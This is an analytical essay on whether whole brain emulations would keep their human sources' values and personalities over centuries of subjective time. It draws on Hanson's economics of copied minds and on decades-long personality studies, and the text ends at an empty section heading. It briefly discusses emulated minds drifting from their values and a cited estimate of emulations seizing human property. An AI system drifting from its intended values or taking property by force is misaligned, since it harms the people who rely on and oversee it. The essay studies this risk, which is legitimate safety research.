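# Value and Personality Drift in Humanlike Minds over Very Long Subjective Durations

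## Emulated minds, subjective time and the meaning of drift

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person, its source, would. A computer could in principle run such a model faster than a living brain works, so that the emulated mind lived through centuries of experience in a few calendar years. Value and personality drift is the possibility that, during those centuries, the mind would stop being the sort of person its source was. This matters because the case for trusting emulations with serious work rests largely on the source's character. Nobody has built such a mind, so the evidence on how one might change comes chiefly from human beings (over decades, in isolation, in power, after injury) and from language models that imitate them.

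### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing a simulation, which need only match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. In 2026, researchers are still working on emulating worms and flies. They have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000. They have imaged roughly one cubic millimetre of the human brain, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, at the resolution of single synapses. When a new connectome of the male fly's central nervous system prompted a series of online demonstrations in 2026, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded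 flies". His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but leaves out the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes joining a fly brain model to a virtual body and calls the result "very much a work-in-progress". Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts human brain emulation in the next few decades, while the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, write that fine-grained emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever.

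A looser case is a model trained to imitate one person from what that person has written or said. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This makes drift harder to identify in an imitation. The imitation may depart from its source because long use has altered it, or because it was asked a question that its training text doesn't answer, in which case the model hasn't changed.

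### The arithmetic of subjective time

Subjective time is time as a running emulation experiences it, and it equals calendar time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a human brain. The table shows this conversion for two speeds.

| Calendar time | At 100 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 1.9 years | 19 years |
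| 1 year | 100 years | 1,000 years |

A working life of forty years would take 146 days at 100 times human speed and a little under 15 days at 1,000 times. At the higher speed, a supervisor who checked on an emulation every Monday would find a mind 19 years older than the week before.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon uses an arms race as an example. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before any other country. If a project with that kind of lead had emulations running a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand subjective years to design safety measures. Salamon counts the extra time as a benefit, and it may be one. But if the same minds ran throughout, without a restart from an earlier copy, the later safety measures would come from minds thousands of subjective years removed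 from the people who were chosen for emulation because of their judgement. Bostrom has considered speeds of up to a million times human thought for artificial minds in general, which would fit more than a thousand years of mental work into a day.

Existing hardware is nowhere near capable of this. Bradley and Saad cite a supercomputer model of the human cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that rate one subjective year would take 600 years, and reaching 100 times human speed would require a 60,000-fold improvement. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10 exaFLOP/s (ten billion billion arithmetic operations a second) and one to three petabytes of memory. They regard memory and the links between processors as the main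 bottlenecks. The two speeds are therefore assumptions that make the problem concrete.

### The inheritance argument and the objection to it

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out three reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 for thinking emulation a safer route to human-level artificial intelligence than the alternatives. First, people could reason about emulations much as they reason about one another. Second, the heavy investment in scanning would give the world some warning. Third, emulations should have motivations and values similar to those of humans because they derive from them, which the paper labels "inheriting human values".

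This last reason is appealing because emulation seems to avoid a problem that designers of other kinds of AI face. They must specify what the system should want, and nobody knows how to write that down completely. Whatever makes an emulation's human source kind or honest has some basis in that person's brain, so a good enough copy of the brain would preserve it. Salamon therefore calls emulations a "relatively known quantity", though she adds a "maybe" to the claim that they would care about human beings.

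If an emulation keeps the values of the person it was copied from, choosing whom to upload becomes a safety measure. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest borrowing from NASA's selection of astronauts, with volunteers and a long training period in which the selectors get to know each candidate. They would look for people who are averse to conflict, care about others' welfare and have little appetite for power. They assume that the emulation starts out indistinguishable from the original, which is why careful selection would help. But they also assume that it then develops separately, shaped by its own experiences, so selection can be expected to help only for a limited time, and they do not work out how long.

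Mineault and colleagues note that human motivation includes aggression and the pursuit of power, which a faithful copy would inherit. They add that people may be unable to reason about minds that run much faster than their own, and that copying even an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, leaves hard questions about identity and values.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) presents a more direct objection, which it credits to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. An emulated brain may be less moral than its source because its environment and abilities will be rather different. This objection applies even to a perfect copy. Someone who trusts an accountant has seen how she behaves among colleagues, subject to the law, with a body that tires and a career of ordinary length. Her record is evidence of how she behaves under those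 conditions, but much weaker evidence of how she would behave if she could copy herself, think a hundred times faster than any auditor and expect never to die.

Everitt and colleagues also report a reply from Jilk and co-authors, who favour AI designs inspired by the brain. They argue that proving things about any kind of general AI will probably be hard, so the lack of a guarantee does not count specially against brain-based designs. Mineault and colleagues argue in a similar spirit that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives. This is a fair defence of emulation as a choice among risky options, but it gives no reason to expect a particular source's values to survive a thousand years of running time. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research but grants that an emulation would be mostly aligned with human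 values, while describing the uploaded person as very powerful and cut off from humanity.

### Traits, values and drift

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Psychologists usually measure traits with questionnaires on the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) and openness to new ideas and experiences.

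A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. Feygin and colleagues adopt a scheme from the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi that sorts values into ten types, including power, security, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). People consider some of their values more important than others, so a change in values will often be a change in how they are ranked. A man who didn't rank honesty below security at thirty may do so at seventy, even though he still cares about honesty. Traits and values can also change separately. A person can grow more anxious while caring about the same things, or stay even-tempered while their values change.

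Drift is a change from the source's values or traits that the source would not have endorsed. The comparison is with the source at the time of the scan, because a living source also keeps changing. If an emulation of a timid doctor grows calmer with practice, the doctor would probably welcome the change, but if it comes to see patients as a nuisance, it has drifted. Many cases will be harder to judge, and distinguishing drift from learning is a philosophical problem. The questionnaires used in empirical studies measure both welcome and unwelcome change, so their figures for change in humans can't be read as figures for drift.

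### Four causes of change

An emulation could come to differ from its source through errors in copying or hardware, biological ageing, accumulated experience or its circumstances.

Operators can largely correct the simplest errors in digital storage by comparing two files bit by bit and replacing a damaged one. Mistakes in the original model are more troublesome. Mineault and colleagues suggest that plasticity and learning rules, which determine how experience changes the connections between neurons, may be the most important properties that a connectome does not specify. A slightly wrong learning rule might go unnoticed in a week of testing but still cause the mind to drift steadily over subjective centuries. Researchers would have little data to check the rule against, because in every organism that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed, recordings of neural activity are at least a hundred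 to a thousand times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

An emulation would avoid any drift caused by biological ageing. Its cells do not die and its arteries do not harden unless programmers write those processes into the model, so the emulated brain of someone scanned at fifty need never grow physically older.

An emulated mind would accumulate experience, since one that could form no new memories would be useless for long work. Zanichelli and colleagues grade emulations on scales whose top levels require full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, and learning over years. The processes that store a new skill can presumably also alter a preference. The quantity of experience would be unprecedented. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live 82 subjective years in thirty calendar days, and after a few more weeks it would have lived longer than any human ever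 has. Operators could limit this accumulation by resetting the mind to a saved state, but it would lose whatever it had learned since. An imitation built on a language model differs because its developers decide whether training continues and how much of its past it can consult.

An emulation's circumstances can include isolation, great power and the lack of a body. Designers have some control over all of these, but running at high speed is isolating in itself. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation waiting ten seconds for a person to answer experiences a wait of about two hours and 47 minutes, so its only practical company would be other fast minds. Zanichelli and colleagues leave undecided whether a faithful emulation must include the whole body or only the brain, and note that an embodied one would have to receive signals such as hormones as well as light and sound.

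Circumstances can also change behaviour from the first day. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica may behave in unintended ways if it receives different inputs, and point to identical twins whose lives take very different courses. Twins share genes, but an emulation would also share its source's memories and habits, so it would probably stay closer to its source than one twin does to the other, at least at first.

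### How studies measure change

Researchers describe change in human personality using a few standard quantities, which an example with five people can illustrate. Suppose the five score 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 on a conscientiousness questionnaire that runs from 1 to 5.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far scores in a population typically fall from their average. Psychologists use it as a unit because the points on a questionnaire have no natural size. The five scores average 3.0, and their squared distances from that average have a mean of 0.5, so the SD is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7. A person who moves from 3.0 to 3.35 has moved half an SD. In a large population whose scores follow a bell curve, that takes the person from the middle to above about 69 percent of people.

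Mean-level change is change over time in a group's average score. If all five people score 0.35 points higher ten years later, the average rises from 3.0 to 3.35, a mean-level change of half an SD.

Rank-order stability measures how far people keep their position relative to one another, as the correlation between their scores at two dates. If all five people's scores rise by the same amount, the correlation is 1.0, even though everyone has changed. If instead the two lowest scorers swap scores, the two highest do the same, and the person in the middle keeps the same score, the correlation drops to 0.8. The average is still 3.0, so the mean-level change is zero.

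Both quantities describe groups, but an operator might be concerned with only one emulation. Mean-level change is the shift to expect in a typical member of the group. The correlation, *r*, indicates how widely individuals' later scores scatter around those predicted from their earlier ones. If the spread of scores is the same at both dates, the typical prediction error is √(1 − *r*²) SDs, which is 0.6 SD for *r* = 0.8. Many people can therefore change noticeably while the population's average stays the same. Some of the scatter is noise, because people who have not changed still answer a questionnaire a little differently the second time, so an uncorrected correlation makes personality look less stable than it is.

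## What the economics of emulated workers predicts

How far an emulation drifts depends partly on how long it runs, and the character of a population of emulations depends on which ones their owners copy. In a market, both are business decisions. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) applies standard economics to a world where emulations, or "ems", are cheap. He expects most copies to last only hours, the longest careers to end within a few subjective centuries, and almost all workers to be copies of a small number of people.

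### From cheap copies to low wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts with an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let somebody pay to copy her. She has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. The copy would know contract law from the start but would not have her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if the copy's wages would give it a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

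The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each new lawyer pushes down the pay of the rest. Copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person. The result would be the same even if most emulations refused to copy themselves, provided that those who accept are too numerous to agree to keep wages up.

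In the book, Hanson expects this process to be nearly complete once engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 small, useful adjustments to emulated minds. Almost all wages would then be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, so if those cost $1,000 a year, hardly anyone would earn more than $4,000. Emulations on such pay need not go hungry or get sick, but they would work perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day.

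### Speed, training and copies that last a day

Doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the cost of running it, and Hanson thinks this holds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He puts the typical worker at 1,000 times, a figure tied to how fast the economy would grow. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that the economy would double about once a month because factories could make workers as fast as any other equipment. At 100 times human speed, a career of one subjective century would take a calendar year, during which the economy would double twelve times and grow about 4,000-fold. The worker's job would probably disappear long before retirement. At 1,000 times human speed, the same career would take about 37 days, and the economy would double only slightly more than once.

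Employers would need to train a worker only once. They would want trainees to vary widely, so that a few turn out exceptionally well. They would then copy the best. Twenty years of training shared among a million copies is about ten minutes per copy. Most workers would be near the age of peak productivity, which Hanson puts at 50 subjective years or more.

Hanson expects most of the work to be done by copies he calls spurs, which start at the beginning of a working day and end, or retire, when it is over. Many of their tasks would take a subjective hour. A spur would cost a half or a third as much as a worker who continues, presumably because nobody has to pay for its leisure and sleep, but whatever it learns would be lost. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

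The typical worker in this economy would therefore have almost no time to drift. A spur copied from a fifty-year-old at nine in the morning has gained only one workday of experience by five in the afternoon. Change would build up only in the minds that continue from one day to the next. But those minds are also the originals for later copies, so a change in one could reach a million others.

### Why a working mind would have to retire

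Hanson expects minds that keep running to lose out to younger competitors "within a subjective few centuries". In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he gives a shorter useful career of "perhaps a subjective century". The 1994 essay allowed for a longer one, suggesting that emulations might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn "after a few hundred or thousand years of subjective experience". On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the book's figure a guess and says that copies of fresh scans of young people would replace the worn-out minds.

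Emulations would retire by running more slowly. An emulation that drops from 1,000 times human speed to human speed costs a thousandth as much to run per calendar year, so modest savings would support it. It would also gather experience a thousand times more slowly. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a calendar year or two, so a retiree at human speed might experience no more than that before the era ends.

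Hanson claims that adaptation itself makes a complex system rigid, even without failing hardware or biological ageing. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* hypothesises that systems that adapt to particular contexts "tend to get more fragile and harder to readapt to new contexts". A car's owner can restore it by replacing worn parts, because the parts are separate. When a firm or a large program adapts, the changes run through its whole structure, so there is seldom a separate part to replace. Hanson sees the same pattern in empires and legal systems, in machine-learning systems that struggle to learn a second domain, and in the human shift from fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) to crystallised intelligence (using what one already knows).

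He explains the process by distinguishing content, which people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, from architecture, which is everything else. The more content a system holds, the harder its architecture is to change. In a mind, a new client's name would be content, while a way of reasoning that decades of other habits depend on would be closer to architecture.

The computer scientist Lemire (2015) disputes the analogy in its strongest case, software. Lemire argues that the Apache web server and Linux became more flexible as they grew. Programmers have patched Apache many times, and Linux, which began as a system for one type of personal computer, now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson replies that such programs last because their core architecture happens to suit a stable problem, and that programmers have to start again when the problem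 changes enough.

This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it harder to test, because a program's survival or abandonment can always be attributed to whether its architecture was suitable. Applying the idea to an emulation would require knowing in advance how much of a lifetime's learning is content, and nobody knows that. Hanson concedes one exception, generalist species, which have kept adapting for aeons without becoming rigid, although he suspects this required large sacrifices. In the podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still maintains that large codebases inevitably rot.

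Even if the analogy is sound, we can't use it to estimate how quickly a mind would become inflexible. A program can become unmanageable in ten years and an empire in five hundred, so neither indicates whether a mind would last eighty years or eight hundred. Inflexibility also differs from drift, since a mind that can no longer learn a new trade may hold its old values more firmly. The employers Hanson describes retire a worker when younger ones do the job better. They would have no commercial reason to retire one that had grown callous but remained productive.

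### Selection among copies

The values of an emulated workforce could also change without any individual mind changing, because employers would copy some people more than others. Among humans, this kind of selection is slow because generations are long and children often reject their parents' values. A copy starts with exactly the values of its original, and employers can make new copies as fast as factories build hardware. Hanson concludes that Darwinian evolution of values would again become a powerful force in history.

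A small example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a market holds 990 copies of Ann and 10 copies of Ben. Ann refuses work that she considers dishonest and Ben seldom does, so on a five-point honesty scale she scores 4 and he scores 2. Employers earn more from Ben's copies, so they increase the number of Bens by 20 percent a week and the number of Anns by 10 percent. The ratio of Bens to Anns therefore grows by a factor of 1.20/1.10, or about 1.09, each week, and after *t* weeks it is (10/990) × (1.20/1.10)^*t*.

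| Calendar weeks | Ben's share of the workforce | Average honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.98 |
| 26 | 9% | 3.82 |
| 52 | 48% | 3.04 |
| 78 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 104 | 99% | 2.02 |

The average falls by almost two points in two years, although every copy still has the same score as its source. If Ben's copies grew by 15 percent a week instead of 20, they would draw level with Ann's after about two years instead of one. This can happen even if no copy lives long, because employers could make each one from a saved state. Comparing individual emulations with their sources would not reveal the shift, but a client who trusted the workforce because most of the original volunteers were like Ann would now be dealing almost entirely with copies of Ben.

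Hanson predicts that the people who multiply would be capable, accept very low pay, and value life even when it is hard. They would care about the long-term return on their copies, so people who are reluctant to copy themselves and people who do so recklessly would both become a smaller share of the population. Those who multiply would also think little of ending a copy, much as someone might not mind losing the memory of a drunken evening. Lenders could speed up this selection by looking for candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values".

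Hanson expects the winners to have some of the traits that a cautious selector would also choose. *The Age of Em* predicts that they would be unusually conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and that they would flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. In Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compares this selection to the domestication of animals. He expects a few hundred human types to supply most of the world's labour and to be more docile, and probably less creative, than people today. An employer might well consider such workers safe, but they would need good judgement as well as docility if the employer's instructions were bad.

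A project that scanned only one person could not select among different people, but selection could still act on differences that arose among that person's copies. Hanson suggests that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the others, including in its values. He also warns that someone could apply crude modifications, such as the equivalent of drugs or torture, and rerun the experiment from the same starting point until the result was profitable. In each case, a small change in one copy matters far more if employers make many copies of it. He writes that once the most extreme of the original volunteers had taken over the market, further evolution could go only as fast as individuals' values drifted with age or adjusted to extreme circumstances.

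Poverty might also change values directly. Hanson tells Fitch that growing wealth has freed people from the religious and social pressures of farming societies and made their values more liberal. On this theory, near-subsistence wages would bring back those pressures and more conservative values. Hanson calls the theory questionable but plausible enough. If it is right, an emulation of someone from a rich country would face pressure to change from its first years of work, long before its mind became rigid.

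Retiring old minds does not remove these dangers, because the population continues. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave human beings and their property alone, since both would depend on the same legal and financial institutions. According to an essay published by Econlib (2016), however, even a 0.5 percent chance per generation of emulations seizing human property would add up over the millennia that they experience in a calendar year. If the chances are independent and emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, the risk per calendar year is about 5 percent with ten generations of a century each, and about 18 percent with forty generations of 25 years each. Selection could also raise the chance from one generation to the next.

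### What the forecast depends on

Low wages and fast selection require strong competition and little regulation. Hanson tells Fitch that he chose such assumptions partly because they let him reach concrete results, a choice he compares to looking for keys under a lamppost. *The Age of Em* accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, though only with extensive surveillance. A government laboratory with a few dozen emulations would not be a competitive market, and its staff could decide which minds to copy. They could still reproduce the case of Ann and Ben by always copying whichever emulation finished its work first.

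Hanson also assumes that emulated brains remain hard to redesign. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a largely favourable review, counts this among the book's most uncertain assumptions. If engineers learned to alter minds freely, they might cure the rigidity that forces workers to retire, but they might also remove something valuable. In a separate post on uploading, Bayesian Investor considers how later optimisation might remove a human feature from emulations, either in one step or in millions of tiny ones. The gradual loss would presumably be harder to notice.

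In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado doubts that emulations would make good workers. People evolved for life in the Palaeolithic and already cope badly with sweets and desk jobs, so he expects minds without bodies to do much worse. If he is right, insanity might end an emulation's career, possibly well before it reaches a century.

Hanson's assumption that emulations will arrive before other advanced AI has aged worse than his others. He told Scientific American, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the computers, scanners and cell models needed for emulation would probably be ready within roughly a century. For other AI, he informally surveyed researchers about how far their subfields had come towards human ability in twenty years. The median answer was 5 to 10 percent, which implies two to four centuries in all. On The Jim Rutt Show, the host put human-level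 software 20 to 80 years away and saw little point in emulations if it came first. Hanson answered that emulations would still matter if they were the best workers at a substantial share of tasks. But his survey predates the large language models that now do much routine programming, while emulation researchers are still working on worms and flies.

If other AI takes over most work, the mass market for emulated labour never appears, and neither do the low wages and selection pressure it would bring. This would not affect the claim that minds grow rigid, which is about brains rather than markets. People might still run a few emulations because they trusted them, and without younger rivals to replace them, those minds could stay in their jobs far longer than Hanson's workers.

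## Personality traits in studies that follow people for decades

The closest human evidence on how a long-running emulation's personality might change comes from psychologists who have tested the same people repeatedly over decades, in one case 63 years apart. In these studies, the average score on most traits moves by less than one standard deviation over a lifetime. People's rankings relative to one another change much more, especially when they are first tested in adolescence.

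### How far the average moves

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined data from 166,971 participants in eight panel studies from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimated a separate average for each trait at every year of age, so the trait's curve could take any shape. Net change is the difference between the averages at 15 and 90. Cumulative change is the sum of the year-to-year differences between those ages, with falls counted as positive amounts.

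| Trait | Net change (SD) | 99% confidence interval | Cumulative change (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | −0.92 to −0.68 | 1.29 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 0.06 to 0.39 | 1.48 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 0.25 to 0.73 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | −0.61 to −0.21 | 1.43 |
| Openness | −0.54 | −0.67 to −0.42 | 1.58 |

The two measures differ because an average can rise at some ages and fall at others. For conscientiousness, rises totalling about 1.2 SD and falls totalling about 0.7 SD would produce both figures in the table.

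The cumulative figures also include estimation error. Each yearly average is slightly too high or too low, and these errors look like change because they don't cancel when absolute differences are added up. Suppose a trait never changed, but the estimate for each age had an independent error of typically 0.01 SD. Neighbouring estimates would differ by about 0.011 SD on average, and 75 such differences would add up to about 0.85 SD. The false total is probably smaller in the real panels, where many of the same people answer in successive years and neighbouring errors are partly shared. Even so, average church attendance had a cumulative change of 1.21 SD although it was almost the same at 90 as at 15, and none of the 32 characteristics that Wright and colleagues measured in SDs had a cumulative change below 0.97. Some of that movement is surely real, but the cumulative figures are best read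 as upper estimates.

The net figures have weaknesses too. No participant was followed from age 15 to 90, so the lifetime curve joins overlapping stretches of different people's lives. Age equals the survey year minus the year of birth, so researchers must make an assumption to separate the effects of ageing from those of history and generation. Wright and colleagues assume that historical and generational effects fluctuate around a steady age trend. All the participants lived in Western democracies.

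Over shorter periods the change can look negligible. Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) concludes that the German panel, one of the eight, shows no significant personality change over 12 years. The conflict with Wright and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because at the average rates they report, extraversion would fall by 0.13 SD and conscientiousness would rise by 0.08 SD over 12 years.

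People may also underestimate the change. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The respondents rated the Big Five as more stable than almost everything else on the list, but in the panels, extraversion had a larger net change than self-esteem or life satisfaction. People who choose someone for emulation may well make the same mistake and expect a reliable colleague to stay reliable for longer than the evidence warrants.

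Psychologists often describe adult personality change as maturation, in which people grow more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic. This pattern is common but not universal. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) reports small average declines in all five traits, including agreeableness and conscientiousness, among 1,110 Mexican-origin adults tested up to six times over 12 years. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* (Abbiati and Cerutti, 2023) covers 244 students followed through the six-year course at Geneva's medical school. The students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 SD, more than three times the lifetime net change in the large panels, while their conscientiousness fell by 0.25 SD. The study had no comparison group outside medicine, so the course may not be the cause. If it is, a demanding shared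 environment can move a group's average within a few years.

### Where stability levels off

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) pooled 152 longitudinal studies to measure how well people keep their rank relative to one another. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation between two tests rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at around 0.74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, drew on studies published since 2005 and found that the correlation levels off much earlier and increases little after 25.

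Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) point out in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* that the studies used to show personality becoming more stable with age compare younger people with older people, but few have observed the same individuals becoming more stable. One study that followed adults for about three years found no increase in stability between early and middle adulthood.

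After the correlation levels off, people keep changing places in the rankings at a roughly constant rate. Much of the gap between 0.74 and 1.0 is measurement noise, since a typical personality scale correlates only about 0.8 with itself when people retake it two weeks later. Dividing 0.74 by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of 0.93 for the correlation without noise. Even with that correlation, a typical middle-aged person would end up about 0.4 SD from their predicted position after seven years, by the formula √(1 − *r*²).

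Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow components of traits are less stable than the broad traits. This matters for emulations because the source may have been chosen for a quite narrow quality. A bank might choose an auditor for her willingness to report her own mistakes, which is only a small part of conscientiousness.

Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyses an early set of repeat tests and estimates a correlation of 0.96 over one year, which implies about 0.65 over ten years and 0.13 over fifty if people change at a constant rate. The rate may not be constant, according to the article, and the longest follow-ups suggest that the correlation falls more slowly.

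### The longest follow-ups

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) used data from Project Talent, which tested more than 440,000 American high-school students in 1960. Fifty years later, Project Talent staff contacted a random subsample, and 1,795 people had usable scores from both dates, when their average ages were 16 and 67. Across ten personality scales, scores at the two ages correlated at 0.23 on average. Correcting for measurement noise raises this to 0.31, but the correction depends on 38 people who took the test twice.

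Average scores shifted by 0.63 SD per scale, mostly towards maturity. Calmness rose by 1.07 SD and social sensitivity, the tendency to put oneself in another's place, by 1.12 SD. Earlier research had found changes of only a quarter to a third of an SD per decade. Damian and colleagues therefore conclude that personality change accumulates over a lifetime and reject the alternative that people keep returning to a personal set point.

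The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. Project Talent followed a single generation, so the effects of ageing are hard to separate from those of fifty years of American history. The questionnaire also shrank from 108 questions in 1960 to five per scale at the follow-up. The surviving 1960 records contain only total scores, in which a skipped question looks the same as a zero, so the teenagers may appear less mature than they were. Damian and colleagues checked the shorter form on 3,934 other adults, and it correlated above 0.83 with the longer one on every scale. In that sample, however, people in their sixties differed from those in their twenties by only about 0.25 SD on average.

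*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found even less continuity. The researchers traced members of a group of 1,208 Scots born in 1936, whose teachers had rated them at 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. By 2012, 417 had died. The 174 who agreed to take part, at about 77, rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The highest correlation between a teacher's rating and a later one was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

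Damian and colleagues attribute this result to measuring each characteristic with a single question and to the change of raters, from teachers to the participants and their friends or relatives. The Scottish data support this explanation. At 77, participants' self-ratings correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with other people's ratings of them from the same year. If teachers would have agreed with the later raters no better than that, even a perfectly stable characteristic would have shown a correlation of 0.26 to 0.48 over the 63 years. A characteristic with the stability that Damian and colleagues estimate, 0.31, would have shown a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.15. The sample is too small to reliably distinguish such a correlation from zero, so the two studies may well be compatible.

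Harris and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between raters. In this model, the stability of moods was 0.26 and of conscientiousness 0.22, though the margin of error for the latter just includes zero. The other four characteristics still showed no clear stability. A study of Hawaiian schoolchildren, which Harris and colleagues review, also suggests that the choice of rater affects the results. Its forty-year correlation for agreeableness was 0.08 when researchers compared teachers' ratings with adult questionnaires, but 0.19 when they used interviewers' ratings of the adults.

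Age at the first test also seems to matter. The table lists the follow-ups that Damian, Harris and their colleagues conducted or reviewed, in order of that age.

| People followed | Ages | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 799 Hawaiian schoolchildren | 6–12, then about 40 years later | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| 174 Scottish pupils | 14 and 77 | none above 0.12 |
| 1,795 American high-school students | 16 and 67 | 0.09 to 0.34 |
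| Harvard alumni | 22 and 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| 99 middle-aged men | about 47 and 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 |

The person scanned for an emulation would presumably be an adult, so the middle-aged men are the closest match. But only 99 of the original 281 men took the test again, and the interval was just thirty years. The low figures for teenagers shouldn't be applied directly to a mind scanned at fifty, but nobody has followed fifty-year-olds for long enough to provide better ones.

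### Predicting one chosen person

With a correlation of 0.31, as in Project Talent, predicting one person's relative position from the first test gives a typical error of 0.95 standard deviations, only 5 percent less than guessing the average.

Selecting exceptional people adds a further problem, because they are more likely to move towards the average for their age than away from it, even if that average is rising. Suppose a project chooses somebody whose true agreeableness is 2 SD above average. The best prediction of that person's later position, relative to people of the same age, is 2 SD multiplied by the correlation between earlier and later agreeableness. Using the rough figure of 0.93 for seven years of middle age, the prediction is 1.86 SD. Using 0.31 for the half-century after adolescence, it is 0.62 SD.

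Psychologists judge whether a person has changed by dividing the difference between two scores by the difference that measurement noise would typically produce. They count a result beyond 1.96 in either direction as reliable change. If a questionnaire's test-retest correlation is 0.8, a score must move by 1.96 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 1.24 SD, to count. This is larger than every lifetime net change in the table from Wright and colleagues, so an operator who gave an emulation such a questionnaire twice could easily miss a change that would be large by human standards.

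Over Project Talent's fifty years, about 40 percent of people changed reliably on any given scale. Of the participants, 98 percent changed reliably on at least one of the ten scales, and only 0.2 percent did so on all ten. The 98 percent figure is less striking given that noise alone would give about 40 percent of people at least one such result on ten independent scales. Still, someone who trusts a person for several qualities should expect at least one of them to shift.

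Damian and colleagues also compared each person's whole pattern of traits at 16 with the same person's pattern at 67. The average correlation was 0.37, but matching teenagers with randomly chosen older participants gave 0.25. Most of the resemblance therefore came from features that people generally share, such as being more sociable than impulsive. After they subtracted the typical pattern, the average correlation was 0.17 for the same person and 0.01 for randomly matched pairs, so on average only a little of what made each person distinctive lasted the fifty years. Individual correlations ranged from −0.80 to 0.97, and nothing in the study could have predicted who would stay the same.

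It is also unclear whose judgement of personality change to rely on. Nguyen and colleagues followed 259 college students, with considerable dropout, and had both the students and people close to them rate the students' personalities. Over a year and a half, the changes that students reported in themselves did not correlate with the changes that their friends and relatives reported. The period was short, so there may have been too little real change for them to agree on. But if the same holds over longer periods, an emulation and its colleagues could sincerely disagree about whether it had changed.

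Medical schools that select by personality face a similar difficulty, though over a much shorter time. In Geneva, students' personality scores at entry and graduation correlated 0.56 on average, which Abbiati and Cerutti consider stable enough to support using such traits in selection. Yet personality, an aptitude test and gender together explained only about 11 percent of the variation in written final-exam results and 15 percent in clinical exam results, and the personality questionnaires do not measure values.

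### Social roles and ageing bodies

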